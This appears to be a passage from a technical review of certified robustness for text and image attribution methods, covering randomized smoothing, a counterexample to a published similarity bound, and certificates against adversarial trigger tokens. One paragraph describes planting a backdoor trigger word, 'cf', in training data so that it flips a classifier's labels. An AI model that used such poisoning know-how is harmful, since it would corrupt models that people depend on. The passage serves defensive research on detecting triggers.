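Computing the scores takes about 0.03 seconds per text and the certificate less than 0.4 seconds, but these times assume that the voting classifier is already running. The classifier needs 1,000 predictions per text in the ordinary experiments and 10,000 for the certificates, where a normal classifier needs one. It also loses accuracy. The BERT-based version classified 79.0% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 92.48% for Yang and Liu's undefended GPT-2 on the same dataset.

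### Smoothing proofs for images

The older proofs for images use random noise, whereas EnsembleSHAP uses random subsets. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight proof for predictions. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, and the proof gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter that label. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to attributions by treating each pixel as having its own label and certifying each label separately.

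The 2024 paper by Wang and Kong averages the attribution itself over noise drawn from a ball of radius r around the image. When an attacker moves the image by less than 2r, the old and new balls overlap, and the overlapping part contributes equally to both averages. From this they derive a minimum cosine similarity:

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²)

Here h is the averaged attribution of the clean image and a is the furthest the attack can move it. Certifying one full-size photograph takes about 15 seconds.

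The printed formula is too generous. Suppose the input is one number, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, and the attribution is 0.1 inside the interval and −1 everywhere above it. Moving the input by 1 shifts the interval to between 0 and 2, and the average attribution goes from 0.1 to −0.45. It has reversed completely, so the cosine similarity is −1, although the formula guarantees at least 0.10. The formula considers only movement at right angles to h, which isn't the worst case. A corrected version is

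T = √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) if a < ‖h‖, and no guarantee otherwise

The second case applies whenever the printed formula gives 0.71 or less. The published values run from 0.17 to 0.64, so they probably don't guarantee anything. None of the 200,000 attacked images that Wang and Kong tested at each setting gave a value below the printed limit, which suggests that real attributions rarely come near the worst case.

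### Added tokens

None of these guarantees covers an adversarial prefix. The image proofs cover only changes up to a given size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* illustrates a radius of 1.0 as changing one pixel by 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. An added token has no comparable size, because the clean input has no corresponding token to measure the change from. Mehrpanah and colleagues also assume a fixed number of tokens in their argument about attention, and they note that extending it to inputs of varying length would be difficult.

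Training methods have a similar gap, because the attacks in *DARE* only replace words. Yang and Liu found that training against small changes didn't help accuracy against triggers, and it may not help attributions either. Training could instead compare each review's attributions with and without a trigger, after matching the tokens, but these studies didn't try that.

Wang and Jia tested added words, though their proof covers only replaced ones. They planted a backdoor by inserting the meaningless word "cf" into 10% of the training texts, then inserted it three times into each test text. This changed the model's label for every short film review tested. The five highest-scoring words included 97.5% of the inserted ones, whereas five random words would have included about a fifth. The result is encouraging, but this model had learned to react to "cf" during training, while an adversarial trigger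 works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

Extending the proof to triggers looks possible if the classifier deletes the unselected words instead of masking them. Every subset without a trigger token would then be exactly the same input as before the attack. With a 20-word review, subsets of four words and a three-token trigger, the share of such subsets is

C(20, 4) / C(23, 4) = 4,845 / 8,855 = 0.55

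where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. If more than 91% of the clean subsets voted for the original label, that label would keep its majority whatever the three tokens were. With a fourth trigger token the share falls to 0.46, and even a unanimous vote on the clean review would no longer be enough.
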